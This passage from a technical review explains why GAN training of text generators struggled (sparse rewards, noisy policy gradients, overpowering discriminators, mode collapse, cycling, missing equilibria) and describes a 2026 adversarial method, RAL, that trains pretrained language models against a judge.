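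Ren and Li reported that InitialGAN did better than likelihood training. But their later paper with Cai, *Unlocking the Power of GANs in Non-Autoregressive Text Generation* (Ren, Cai and Li, 2023), found that a likelihood-trained transformer, the type of network behind current language models, did better than InitialGAN. On news sentences, the transformer's Fréchet distance from real text was 0.014, against 0.025 for InitialGAN (lower is better).

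The same comparison includes NAGAN, a GAN that uses the straight-through estimator and produces all the words of a sentence at once. Its distance was 0.748, the worst of any model tested. Ren and colleagues' own GAN, which also produces all the words at once but generates vectors, had a distance of 0.026. They attribute the difference to NAGAN's biased gradient, though the two systems differ in other ways.

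### When almost every sentence fails

Even a perfectly unbiased gradient estimate is useless if all the samples earn the same reward. Suppose a sentence is acceptable only if every token is, and that each token is acceptable with the same probability, independently of the others. The proportion of acceptable sentences is then as follows:

| Chance that each token is acceptable | 20-token sentence | 50-token sentence |
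|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about 1 in 10^15 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 0.5% |
| 0.97 | 54% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 82% | 61% |

If each token has a 0.5 chance of being acceptable, a generator trained on batches of 64 twenty-token sentences would produce an acceptable sentence about once every 16,000 batches. At 0.9, it would produce about eight in every batch. A modest improvement in the generator can therefore turn a nearly absent signal into a useful one, which explains why nearly every text GAN began with likelihood training. Semeniuta and colleagues found that without this training, most GANs that sample words hardly did better than random output.

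The table overstates the problem. A real discriminator gives a probability instead of a pass or fail, so a half-right sentence may score slightly higher than a jumbled one, though the difference can be tiny. According to Che and colleagues, nearly all samples commonly get very low scores in GAN training, and even a carefully chosen baseline doesn't solve this. They found that generators had trouble getting steady positive rewards even after careful pretraining.

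MaliGAN divides each sample's reward by the total for its batch. If three sentences score 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002, their raw rewards are almost the same, but their shares of the total are about 25%, 25% and 50%. The generator can then learn from any batch in which some sentences are better than others. But when every sentence is bad, a small error in the discriminator's scores can also become a large difference in reward.

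Che and colleagues also shortened the task. They took the first part of each sentence from real text and let the generator write only the end, then gradually gave it more to write. In the simplified model above, a generator that gets half its tokens right would get the last three tokens right one time in eight.

Credit assignment, or working out which choices led to the reward, is also difficult. If a twenty-word sentence gets a low score because of one bad word, REINFORCE makes all twenty words less likely. The nineteen good words will also appear in better sentences, so the errors eventually cancel out, but this takes many samples.

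### Rewards for individual words

SeqGAN's method of completing the sentence several times from each word takes a lot of computation. With 16 completions per position, a twenty-word sentence requires sampling 3,040 extra words and scoring 304 extra sentences. *Adversarial Sub-sequence for Text Generation* (2019) criticises this computational burden and says the method may also give very noisy gradients.

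This method doesn't solve the problem of sparse rewards either, because the generator being trained also writes the completions. If each word it writes has a 50% chance of being acceptable, nineteen acceptable words will follow a good first word only about once in 500,000 attempts. The averages are therefore informative only when the generator is already fairly good.

A cheaper alternative is a discriminator that reads the sentence one word at a time and gives a score after each. Semeniuta and colleagues compared the options using the same small generator:

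| Training | Human rating (1 to 5) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Distinct 4-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 3.37 | 0.273 | 43,500 |
| GAN, one reward per sentence | 3.49 | 0.316 | 34,900 |
| GAN, reward at every word | 3.27 | 0.364 | 56,200 |
| GAN, averaged completions | 2.78 | 0.348 | 38,200 |

The compute-heavy completions gave the lowest human rating, and neither way of rewarding individual words improved on the single reward in either of the first two columns. But all these GANs started from a likelihood-trained generator, and low learning rates kept them close to it. The experiment therefore shows that finer rewards did little for a generator that could already write, but it doesn't test whether they help a generator learn to write from scratch.

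ScratchGAN did test this, since it had no likelihood training to start from. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues expected that a reward for whole sentences would teach it nothing at first, because the discriminator could easily reject everything it wrote. Their discriminator instead judges the sentence so far after every word, and the reward at position t is

r_t = 2D(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}) − 1

This runs from −1, when the discriminator is sure the text is generated, to +1, when it is sure the text is real. A plausible first word can now earn a positive reward even if the rest of the sentence is nonsense. Each word also gets credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor γ for every step:

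R_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The best setting for news text was γ = 0.23, so a reward two words later counted for only about 5% of its full value. For Wikipedia text it was 0.79, so the same reward counted for 62%. The results weren't sensitive to the exact value. The method needs only one pass of the discriminator per sentence, but the discriminator has to judge unfinished sentences, which is harder.

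### Large batches and a restrained discriminator

Per-word rewards alone weren't enough for ScratchGAN. When de Masson d'Autume and colleagues added its components one at a time, increasing the batch size helped most. They used 512 sentences per update for news and 768 for Wikipedia. Random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so an estimate from 512 sentences is about 2.8 times less noisy than one from 64. Larger batches require only more computation, because the generator can produce as many samples as needed. ScratchGAN also used a moving average of past rewards as the baseline, which helped on some datasets.

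They also restrained the discriminator with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and with penalties on large weights. A discriminator that has memorised the real sentences can reject every new sentence, however good, so its scores don't help the generator improve. On a small dataset, the discriminator memorised the text so quickly that they moved to larger datasets.

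Together, these changes reduced the Fréchet distance on news text to 0.015, from 0.084 for a similar GAN without them. Training took one to five days on a single graphics processor.

### Sampling more cautiously

In *ColdGANs*, Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2020) changed how the generator sampled during training. At a temperature of 1, each word has some chance of coming from the long tail of unlikely words. Citing earlier work, they note that the first such word is expected within three words, and that the chance of at least one within twenty is more than 99.96%. Most sentences the generator samples in training therefore contain an unlikely word, and it would rarely write them at a lower temperature.

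They also found that discriminators are reliable only on the kind of text they were trained on. They trained one discriminator on news summaries sampled from the generator at temperature 1. On average, it gave real summaries a 0.79 probability of being human, and temperature 1 samples 0.23. But it gave 0.76 to the generator's most likely outputs, drawn at temperature 0, so it could hardly tell them from human writing. The reward was therefore least accurate on the outputs people usually want from a summariser.

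ColdGANs therefore sample at a low temperature and train the discriminator on the same samples. To keep estimating the gradient for the ordinary generator p_G, they weight each sample by how much the colder distribution q over-represents it:

∇E[R(x)] = E_{x ~ q}[(p_G(x)/q(x)) · R(x) ∇log p_G(x)]

A sentence that q produces four times as often as p_G gets a weight of one quarter. These weights keep the average correct, but a sentence that q rarely produces can get a huge weight, so Scialom and colleagues capped the weights at 5 and corrected for the cap.

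They tested the method with T5-small, a pretrained model with 60 million parameters, as both generator and discriminator. The generator wrote questions about a passage and summarised news articles. Both tasks have reference answers, so BLEU suits them.

| Training | BLEU-4, questions | BLEU-4, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 19.65 | 15.94 |
| GAN, temperature 1 | 18.84 | 13.23 |
| GAN, temperature 0.2 | 20.23 | 16.04 |
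| GAN, mostly excluding unlikely words | 20.55 | 16.86 |

The GAN did worse than likelihood training with ordinary sampling, as in earlier studies, but better with cautious sampling. The best version's results varied by less than 0.09 BLEU over ten runs, so luck is unlikely to explain the gain. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator's sampling, because the discriminator also learned from the cautious samples. On news sentences generated without a prompt, ColdGANs beat likelihood training along the whole curve of BLEU against Self-BLEU, although that pair of measures is unreliable, as explained earlier.

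The gain was smaller with BART, a larger pretrained model, whose BLEU-4 on questions rose from 22.68 to 23.05. Human raters found its questions more fluent (4.36 against 3.80 out of 5) but slightly less answerable (4.01 against 4.11).

ColdGANs used a binary reward, 1 if the discriminator classified the text as human-written and 0 otherwise. Scialom and colleagues concluded that this isn't a limitation if sampling stays close to the likely outputs and the generator starts out good enough. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a small rise in the quality of each token makes success common. The generator has to start out good because one that rarely writes an acceptable sentence would gain little from sampling its most likely outputs more often.

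### What likelihood training gets without sampling

With an ideal discriminator, as noted earlier, MaliGAN's reward equals p_data/p_G and its policy gradient equals the likelihood gradient. Che and colleagues' identity takes only a few lines to derive, because p_G cancels:

E_{x ~ p_G}[(p_data(x)/p_G(x)) ∇log p_G(x)]
= Σ_x p_G(x) · (p_data(x)/p_G(x)) ∇log p_G(x)
= Σ_x p_data(x) ∇log p_G(x)
= E_{x ~ p_data}[∇log p_G(x)]

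The last line is the likelihood gradient, which is an average over real sentences and requires no generated sentences or discriminator. The first line is an average over generated sentences and requires a discriminator to estimate the ratio. The two lines are equal as long as the generator gives every real sentence nonzero probability.

GAN training can be much noisier than likelihood training even when the average update is the same. Suppose a sentence makes up 1% of the real data, but the generator produces it only once in a million samples. Its reward should be 10,000. With batches of 512, the sentence would appear about once in 2,000 batches and cause a huge update. In likelihood training, it would appear once in every hundred training sentences, with a weight of 1. The GAN therefore depends on a rare sample and on the discriminator scoring it accurately. Likelihood training still has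 some noise, since each batch contains only part of the data, but none of it comes from the generator's samples or the discriminator's mistakes.

Likelihood training on real text also solves the credit problem. At each position, it raises the score of the true word in proportion to 1 − p and lowers the score of every other word in proportion to p, where p is the word's current probability. In the news dataset that ScratchGAN used, this corrects the scores of about 5,700 words at once, all based on the true word. A policy gradient can make a sampled word less likely, but a low reward doesn't show which word would have been better.

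Another reason Che and colleagues divided the rewards by the batch total was that the ratio could become extremely large. They explain that a batch of reasonable size will almost never contain the sentences with the most extreme ratios, so the estimate effectively leaves them out. This makes training steadier, but the omitted sentences are real ones that the generator hardly ever produces, and it has the most to learn from them.

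MaliGAN can work with an imperfect discriminator. Che and colleagues proved that, with enough samples, the update still reduces the distance from the data if every score lies between 0.5 and its ideal value. For example, a sentence that deserves 0.8 may get 0.6, but not 0.4 or 0.9. Scialom and colleagues object that such strong assumptions rarely hold in practice. Their own discriminator gave generated summaries a score of 0.76, which suggests how far off the scores can be.

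The identity holds only for this reward. SeqGAN uses D itself as the reward, so its average update differs from the likelihood gradient even when the discriminator is ideal. Reducing the noise would not turn it into likelihood training.

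## Why did discriminators overpower generators, and why did generators collapse onto a few outputs?

A discriminator overpowers a generator when it rejects generated text so reliably that its scores no longer show which samples are better. This happens easily with text because small flaws in each word add up over a sentence. Generators collapse because the best way to exploit the current discriminator is to write only the one type of sentence it scores highest, even though the game as a whole rewards variety. Both problems come from training the two networks in turn, so a noise-free gradient would not have removed them.

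### Why a near-perfect discriminator exists

In practice, a fully trained discriminator's error falls to zero, although in theory it should still make some mistakes, with the number depending on how close the generator is to the data. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) explains why this happens with images. An image generator turns a short list of random numbers into thousands of pixel values, so its outputs form a thin sheet within the space of all possible images. Real images probably lie on a thin sheet too. Two sheets of paper at random angles in a room meet along a line, if at all, and the two sets of images likewise barely overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that a discriminator can then classify every image correctly, apart from a negligible set, and have a gradient of zero at almost all of them.

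They tested this by training an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 epochs (passes through the data), freezing the generator and training a new discriminator against it. The discriminator sometimes reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. It could even tell the 25-epoch generator's images from real ones, though they looked remarkably good. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the ideal GAN minimises, stays at its maximum of log 2 however close together the two sheets are, so moving closer to the data doesn't improve the generator's score.

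The proof doesn't apply directly to most text GANs. A generator that samples words gives every possible sentence some probability, however small, so real and generated text technically overlap everywhere. But the ideal discriminator's score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, and that ratio is a product over all the words. Suppose the generator gives each word of a real sentence a probability 10% lower than its true probability:

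| Length of sentence | Generator's probability ÷ true probability | Ideal score for the real sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| 20 words | 0.12 | 0.89 |
| 50 words | 0.005 | 0.995 |

A discriminator can recognize generated text from fifty words even when the flaw in each word is almost undetectable. Actual text GANs had much larger flaws, as ScratchGAN's high perplexity shows.

### What happens to the gradient

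The original generator loss, log(1 − D), goes flat in this situation, as noted earlier, and the size of the effect is easy to calculate. A discriminator computes a raw score s and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The slopes of the two usual generator losses with respect to s are

d/ds log(1 − D) = −D
d/ds (−log D) = −(1 − D)

If the discriminator gives a sample a 0.5 chance of being real, both slopes have size 0.5. If it gives the sample a 0.001 chance, the first slope has size 0.001 and the second 0.999. With log(1 − D), the generator therefore learns least from its worst samples. Arjovsky and Bottou measured this loss of gradient by training a new discriminator against a frozen generator. The generator's gradient shrank by up to five orders of magnitude within 4,000 discriminator updates.

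Switching to −log D fixes the scale by multiplying each sample's gradient by (1 − D)/D, without changing its direction. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* (2017) makes this point and warns that a non-zero gradient can still be useless. If the raw score is almost flat around a generated image, its slope there may be mostly error. When Arjovsky and Bottou repeated their measurement with −log D, the gradients grew larger and noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the GAN had already converged. Following these gradients made the images worse in every case.

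Goodfellow argued in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that it is fine for the discriminator to overpower the generator, because a GAN works by estimating the ratio of the data's probability density to the generator's, and only an optimal discriminator estimates it correctly. He recommended a better loss if the gradient vanishes, and training the discriminator to output 0.9 instead of 1 for real examples if it is overconfident. But he acknowledged that giving the discriminator extra updates did not usually bring a clear improvement.

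The evidence from text is mixed. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues tried five discriminator updates for each generator update, without success. Yet in ScratchGAN's best settings, the discriminator's learning rate was about 98 times the generator's on news and 18 times on Wikipedia text. Good results were evidently possible with a fast-learning discriminator, at least with ScratchGAN's restraints against memorising the data.

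### Why policy gradients are left with noise

A policy gradient uses only the rewards of sampled sentences, not the discriminator's slope. If every sentence scores 0.001, the average update is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't change the average update. In a finite batch the updates don't cancel exactly, so the generator moves in a random direction. Subtracting a baseline of 0.001 removes this movement, but it makes every update zero, so the generator learns nothing.

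Now suppose one sentence is slightly better and should score 0.0012, while the others should score 0.0010. If the discriminator's scores are typically off by 0.0005, the ranking within a batch depends mostly on those errors. Using log D as the reward widens the gap between the better sentence and the others to 0.18, but an error that halves a score then changes the reward by 0.69, so the errors can still outweigh the real difference.

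The optimiser can make this worse. Semeniuta et al. and de Masson d'Autume et al. both used Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so tiny rewards don't guarantee small steps. A generator that is learning almost nothing can still drift quickly away from its starting point.

### Mode collapse as a best reply

Goodfellow and colleagues warned in the first GAN paper that a generator trained for too long without updating the discriminator would turn many random inputs into the same output. They called this "the Helvetica scenario", now known as mode collapse. *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) explains it as the generator's best response to a frozen discriminator, which is to produce only the output that the discriminator scores highest. Each ordinary generator update therefore moves the generator partway towards producing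 only that output.

An example with two types of sentence, a and b, shows how this works. Each makes up half of the real data, but the generator writes a 90% of the time and b 10% of the time. The ideal discriminator gives these scores:

D(a) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9) = 0.357
D(b) = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.833

The generator should write more b, and the scores point that way. But they contain no indication of how much more. If q is the share of a, the generator's average score is

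0.357q + 0.833(1 − q)

This is a straight line, so its highest point is at one end. The correct answer, an even split, scores 0.595, while writing only b scores 0.833. A generator that trains against these scores for long enough will stop writing a altogether.

Retraining the discriminator reverses the generator's best reply. The generator now writes only b, so a scores 0.5/0.5 = 1 and b scores 0.5/1.5 = 0.333. The best reply is now to write only a. After the next retraining it is to write only b again, and so on. The generator always produces something that occurs in the real data, but never the right mixture. In this pattern, called cycling, each player returns to an old strategy because its opponent is no longer trained to counter it.

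Whether the generator reaches the even split depends on the size and timing of the updates. The ideal objective is not at fault, because the even split is its unique best solution. Suppose q, the share of a, changes by η(D(a) − D(b)) at each update, within the limits of 0 and 1, and the discriminator retrains fully before the next one. With η = 0.2, q goes from 0.90 to 0.80, 0.74 and 0.69, and continues towards 0.5. With η = 3, it jumps to 0, then 1, then 0 again. Small steps also fail if the discriminator retrains too slowly. If its scores stay fixed at 0.357 for a and 0.833 for b, a generator with η = 0.2 produces only b after ten updates.

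This agrees with the convergence proof by Goodfellow and colleagues, which assumes an optimal discriminator at every step and "sufficiently small updates" to the generator's distribution. The order of optimization in min_G max_D also matters, because the objective scores a generator after the discriminator has adapted to it, which favours the even split. Training against a frozen discriminator reverses the order, so the generator adapts last.

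### Is the loss function to blame?

Arjovsky and Bottou offered another explanation for the missing variety. They proved that, with an ideal discriminator, the gradient of the −log D loss equals the gradient of

KL[P_G ‖ P_data] − 2·JSD

where P_G is the generator's distribution and P_data the real one. In this direction, as explained earlier, the KL divergence lets a generator drop part of the data at little cost. The minus sign also looked like a fault to them, since on its own that term pushes the two distributions apart. *Inception Score, Label Smoothing, Gradient Vanishing and -log(D(x)) Alternative* doubts that the theorem is correct.

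The theorem holds, and the minus sign is less harmful than it looks. The two terms combine into 2·KL[M ‖ P_data], where M is an equal mixture of real and generated data. This is zero only when the generator matches the data, so the loss pushes the generator toward the data overall. But it penalises omissions only lightly. In the two-type example, a generator that writes only a has a loss of 0.26, while the divergence that likelihood training minimises would be infinite.

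Goodfellow concluded in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that mode collapse came from a defect in the training procedure, not from the choice of divergence. GANs trained to minimise the same divergence as maximum likelihood still produced only a few types of output. And KL[P_G ‖ P_data] favours covering as many types as the model can represent, whereas GANs often covered fewer.

Experiments by Metz and colleagues support him. They trained a small GAN on points in eight clusters arranged in a ring. The generator moved from one cluster to the next and never covered more than one properly at a time. They then "unrolled" the discriminator, which meant simulating several of its future updates before each generator update and calculating how the generator's update would affect them. This reduced the calculated benefit of moving towards a single cluster, because the calculation included the discriminator's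 response. With ten simulated updates, the same generator soon spread over all eight clusters.

They also built a dataset with 1,000 types of image, one for each combination of three handwritten digits, and counted how many types the generator produced:

| Size of discriminator relative to generator | Ordinary training | Ten simulated updates |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 31 | 327 |
| One half | 628 | 817 |

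The generator's size was the same within each row, so its lack of capacity can't explain all the missing types. The discriminator's size also mattered, perhaps because a small discriminator can't track many types at once.

Another test used an LSTM, the kind of network most text GANs used, as a generator that drew handwritten digits one column at a time. Under ordinary training, it collapsed and moved through a series of digit-like blobs. With twenty simulated updates, it appeared to cover the whole dataset.

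It can be harder for a text generator to leave a collapsed state, because a policy gradient learns only from what the generator samples. If one type of sentence falls to one in a thousand samples, a batch of 64 has about a 6% chance of containing an example. Most updates therefore include no sentence of that type, even if the discriminator would score it at almost 1. As a result, the generator may stay stuck on another type for a long time instead of cycling quickly between types. Ren and Li describe cycling in text GANs whose generators output word vectors, which avoids this sampling problem. In those GANs, the discriminator learns to recognise the generator's near-identical sentences, which drives the generator to another type.

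### Why training can go in circles

In the two-type example, small steps and full retraining lead to the right answer. This remedy isn't always available. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed this with the Dirac-GAN, a GAN in which each network has just one parameter. All the real data sit at the point 0 on a line. The generator puts all its output at a point θ, and the discriminator gives each point x the score ψx, so ψ is the slope of a straight line. In their notation, a high score means "generated". In the simplest version, the discriminator tries to raise ψθ and the generator tries to lower it. With very small steps, the parameters change at these rates:

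dθ/dt = −ψ
dψ/dt = θ

The only equilibrium is θ = ψ = 0, where the generator matches the data and the discriminator is flat. The squared distance from that point, θ² + ψ², changes at the rate 2θ(−ψ) + 2ψθ = 0, so the two parameters circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance. When the generator reaches the data at 0, the discriminator's slope is steepest and pushes the generator past the data. The discriminator then has to reverse its slope, and the process repeats.

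Steps of ordinary size don't help. If both networks update simultaneously with learning rate h, each update multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the distance grows by about 64% over 100 updates, so the parameters spiral outwards. When the networks took turns updating, Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles and no sign of convergence. Training the discriminator to its optimum between steps isn't possible, because whenever θ isn't 0, a steeper slope always scores better. Giving the discriminator a higher learning rate didn't help either.

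A penalty on the discriminator's slope does make training converge. It changes the second equation to dψ/dt = θ − γψ, where γ is the penalty's strength. The squared distance now changes at the rate −2γψ², so the circle shrinks to the equilibrium. Mescheder and colleagues proved that similar penalties make more general GANs converge if training starts close enough to an equilibrium and the learning rate is small. Adding noise to the discriminator's inputs also made the Dirac-GAN converge. The −log D loss did so in theory, but extremely slowly.

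Newer losses have the same weakness. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) applies the Dirac test to a loss that compares real and generated samples in pairs. Training cycles without a penalty but converges locally with one. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists cycling and mode collapse among the limitations of GANs.

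### Games with no equilibrium

Some GAN games have no Nash equilibrium for training to circle or reach, as Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020) proved in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by changing only its own. If the generator can match the data exactly, there is an equilibrium in which it does so and the discriminator gives everything the same score. If the generator is too limited to match the data, there may be no equilibrium.

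In one of Farnia and Ozdaglar's cases, the real data follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2, but the generator can produce only bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 or less. If it centres its widest curve on 0, it produces too many values near the middle and too few far out. The ideal discriminator then gives a score of 0.33 at 0, 0.69 at 2 and 0.94 at 3. If the discriminator is frozen there, the generator gains by moving its whole curve to one side. The discriminator then lowers its scores on that side, and the generator gains by moving again. Farnia and Ozdaglar proved that no choice of curve and discriminator is stable. They also found that some types of GAN do have an equilibrium when the generator has the opposite limit and can't produce anything as narrow as the data.

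They also checked whether successful image GANs had reached an equilibrium. They trained three standard types on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator updates, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000. At an equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered its loss. In all six cases the loss fell rapidly and the images lost all their quality, so the good images had depended on a discriminator that kept training. The experiment shows that training had not stopped at an equilibrium, though these games may still have had one.

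Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a weaker standard, the proximal equilibrium, which lets the discriminator respond to the generator's move but penalizes it for moving far. *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap* (2021) places this between a Nash equilibrium, where the discriminator can't respond at all, and a Stackelberg equilibrium, where the generator moves first and the discriminator responds freely. The small recurrent networks in text GANs could not match the full distribution of news sentences, so the guarantee of a Nash equilibrium did not apply to them either.

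### Why text made both problems worse

Text from an untrained generator is very easy to detect. One of ScratchGAN's first samples begins "because kicking firm transparency accommodation Tim earnings". A discriminator needs only one reliable cue to reject such text, and the cue may have nothing to do with meaning. For example, discriminators could detect soft outputs because the values weren't whole numbers. A discriminator that already succeeds with one cue gains little by learning others. This may be why ScratchGAN's discriminator initially missed that the generator avoided very short and very long sentences, even though the flaw was obvious. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues largely corrected this by giving the discriminator the position of each word.

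The standard fixes for image GANs also work less well on text. Researchers can blur the boundary between real and generated images by adding a little noise to the pixels, but they can't change a word by a small amount. They can add noise to word vectors or penalise the discriminator's slope with respect to those vectors, but a policy gradient doesn't use that slope.

TextGAN, a 2017 system that trains the generator to match the discriminator's internal features, collapsed severely. Caccia and colleagues list its Self-BLEU-5 on news sentences as 0.96, against 0.24 for real text, so its outputs were nearly identical to one another. LeakGAN's developers had suggested sampling at a higher temperature during training to increase variety. But when Caccia and colleagues trained 30 GANs that differed only in this temperature, they found that raising it reduced variety. The generators adapted by making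 their predictions sharper, so their output was less varied when the temperature returned to normal.

The usual combination of likelihood pretraining and small adversarial steps limited both problems. Pretraining helped the generator get some useful rewards, and small steps gave the discriminator time to respond before the generator moved too far towards one type of output. But this combination also kept the generator close to the pretrained language model, and larger steps would have risked a greater loss of variety. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues thought that staying so close to the pretrained model was probably why text GANs had improved so little on ordinary language models.

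ScratchGAN used no pretraining and didn't collapse, which shows that collapse wasn't inevitable. Its developers' failed experiments also suggest which remedies mattered less. They tried training against past versions of the opponent, a defence against cycling that foreshadowed the replay buffers in later systems, but it gave no improvement. Training the generator against a simple discriminator first and a more complex one later also failed. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues suspected that the two networks need to be closely matched in quality, which is hard to achieve when either has trained without the other.

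## Do adversarially trained text generators work now that language models are strong?

Adversarial training of text generators now works on some tasks. In 2026, two research groups trained pretrained language models against a discriminator and, on several tasks, outperformed likelihood training on the same examples. In one experiment, a model learned to multiply four-digit numbers from the discriminator's scores alone, and did as well as a model whose answers a program checked. But likelihood training still did clearly better on a chemistry task. The new experiments differ from the old ones in model size, training method and task, so it is hard to tell which change led to the better results.

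### Rival explanations of the failure

One explanation is that the adversarial objective has nothing to offer for text, however well researchers optimise it. Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022), in *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, argue that fooling a discriminator is a roundabout way to maximise likelihood. Their simplest case is a log-linear model, which bases the probability of a text x on a weighted sum of features:

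p_G(x) = exp(Σ_i θ_i f_i(x)) / Z

Each feature f_i(x) is a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of words that are "the". θ_i is the feature's weight, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. The divergence that likelihood training minimises then has the gradient

∂KL[p_data ‖ p_G]/∂θ_i = E_{x ~ p_G}[f_i(x)] − E_{x ~ p_data}[f_i(x)]

In likelihood training, the gradient of the loss for each feature's weight is the feature's average in generated text minus its average in real text, so it also measures how well the feature works as a discriminator. If "the" makes up 6% of real words and 4% of generated ones, the gradient is −0.02. Training therefore raises the weight of "the", which would also fool a discriminator that counts the word. When no feature separates the two kinds of text, every gradient is zero and the likelihood is at its maximum. A GAN that used these features and converged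 would produce the maximum likelihood model, which ordinary training reaches with less computation.

The last layer of a neural language model has this log-linear form. For models that predict one token at a time, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also give an algorithm that lowers the model's loss using any discriminator that can tell real next tokens from generated ones.

They acknowledge that maximizing likelihood and fooling a discriminator can conflict when a model is too crude. Suppose a model describes the ages of everyone alive as evenly spread between 0 and m. Maximum likelihood sets m to 119, the age of the oldest person when they wrote, because any lower value would give that person's age zero probability. About a sixth of the model's samples would then be 100 or older, which a discriminator would easily detect. A more flexible model could achieve both goals.

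This argument explains why a text GAN would gain nothing over likelihood training, but text GANs did worse, so something must also have gone wrong in training. Policy gradients were noisy, most samples received similarly low rewards, and discriminators easily outperformed generators. If these were the main causes, better reinforcement learning should make text GANs work even with small networks.

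The networks may also have been too small. Gwern's essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* argues that image GANs are unstable mainly when small models train on small datasets. Its main evidence is BigGAN, a 2018 image generator. When BigGAN's developers enlarged the model and moved from about a million images to 300 million, training didn't diverge, even without retuning. A volunteer group that included Gwern saw similar stability on about 110 million images, although a software bug kept image quality low.

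Image GANs are only loosely comparable to text GANs, because an image generator gets a gradient for every pixel. Small size alone also can't explain why text GANs lost to likelihood-trained networks that were just as small. It could help explain the loss only if adversarial training depends more on a capable generator than likelihood training does. Sparse rewards could create that dependence, because a weak generator almost never writes an acceptable sentence to learn from, while a pretrained model can write many from the start.

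### How Reinforced Adversarial Learning works

The most direct test of these explanations comes from Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), has the same two players as SeqGAN and even the same reward, the discriminator's probability that an output is real. They call the discriminator a judge. Both players are pretrained models from the Qwen3 family, and the training data are tasks paired with reference answers. Each round has four steps:

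1. The generator makes several attempts at each task, usually eight. In each attempt it writes out some reasoning and then a final answer.
2. The judge reads the task and the final answer, but not the reasoning. It outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one, and the probability of A is the reward. Badly formatted attempts earn zero.
3. A policy gradient makes the better attempts at each task more likely. A penalty discourages the generator from moving far from the pretrained model.
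4. The judge trains as a classifier on the new answers and the matching references.

The policy gradient is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which current reasoning models often use. It converts each reward r_i into an advantage by comparing it with the other attempts at the same task:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Four attempts with rewards of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002 get the same advantages as four with rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. A judge that rejects everything can still provide a useful training signal if it ranks the attempts correctly, but this rescaling also magnifies the judge's errors. MaliGAN's rescaling had a similar effect and the same weakness.

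Bou and colleagues added an update gate to stop the judge from overpowering the generator. The gate skips the judge's update whenever its recent accuracy is above a threshold, which was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. After 20 or 50 skipped updates in a row, the judge trains anyway, so it doesn't fall too far behind the generator. Bou and colleagues assume that an overpowering discriminator does harm in practice, although Goodfellow had argued that it was fine in principle.

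Bou and colleagues used two further stabilisers for their hardest task, writing grant abstracts. The first is a replay buffer that stores answers from the last 500 batches. Each judge update includes 512 of these answers alongside 1,024 new ones. This is meant to prevent cycling, since the generator gains little by returning to an old trick that the judge still detects. The second is an averaged judge. One copy of the judge trains normally, while another supplies the rewards and moves only 0.5% of the way towards the first at each update. A sudden change in the trained copy therefore takes about 140 updates to be half reflected in the rewards. Bou and colleagues report no runs without these stabilisers, so it is unclear how much each one helps.

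### Tasks with checkable answers

Bou and colleagues first chose three tasks on which a program can check the answers, but did not give RAL the results of those checks. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers. In the second, Countdown-Code, the model gets three or four numbers and must combine them to reach a target, writing the expression into a small Python file. The third was working out a molecule's chemical formula from SMILES, a notation that describes its structure as a line of text.

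RAL was compared with training on a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check of correctness, and with supervised fine-tuning, which is likelihood training of a pretrained model on the reference answers. The small judge was the same size as the generator (0.6, 1.7 or 8 billion parameters, depending on the task). The large judge had 4 billion parameters for multiplication and 32 billion for the other tasks.

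| Training | Multiplication | Countdown-Code | Chemical formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.005 | 0.449 | 0.945 |
| Verifiable reward | 0.938 | 0.858 | 0.679 |
| RAL, small judge | 0.861 | 0.718 | 0.773 |
| RAL, large judge | 0.949 | 0.878 | 0.816 |

The multiplication and chemistry scores are accuracies. The Countdown-Code score is an average reward, in which a well-formed wrong answer earns 0.2.

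With a large judge, RAL matched the verifiable reward on multiplication and Countdown-Code. Its small leads there are within the margins of error, and it also trained for longer. On chemistry, its lead is too large to be chance. Bou and colleagues suggest that this is because a right-or-wrong reward gives the generator nothing to learn from when all its attempts at a task are wrong. If the generator is right 10% of the time, all eight attempts fail on 43% of tasks. The judge can still score a nearly correct formula above a bad one in those cases, so it seems to have reduced reward sparsity, whereas the discriminator in early text GANs was a source of it.

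The very low score for supervised fine-tuning on multiplication is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fine-tuned models had to answer immediately while the RAL models could work through the problem first. The references contain only the final answer, so likelihood training has no intermediate steps to learn from. RAL can train without them because it rewards whatever reasoning leads to a convincing answer.

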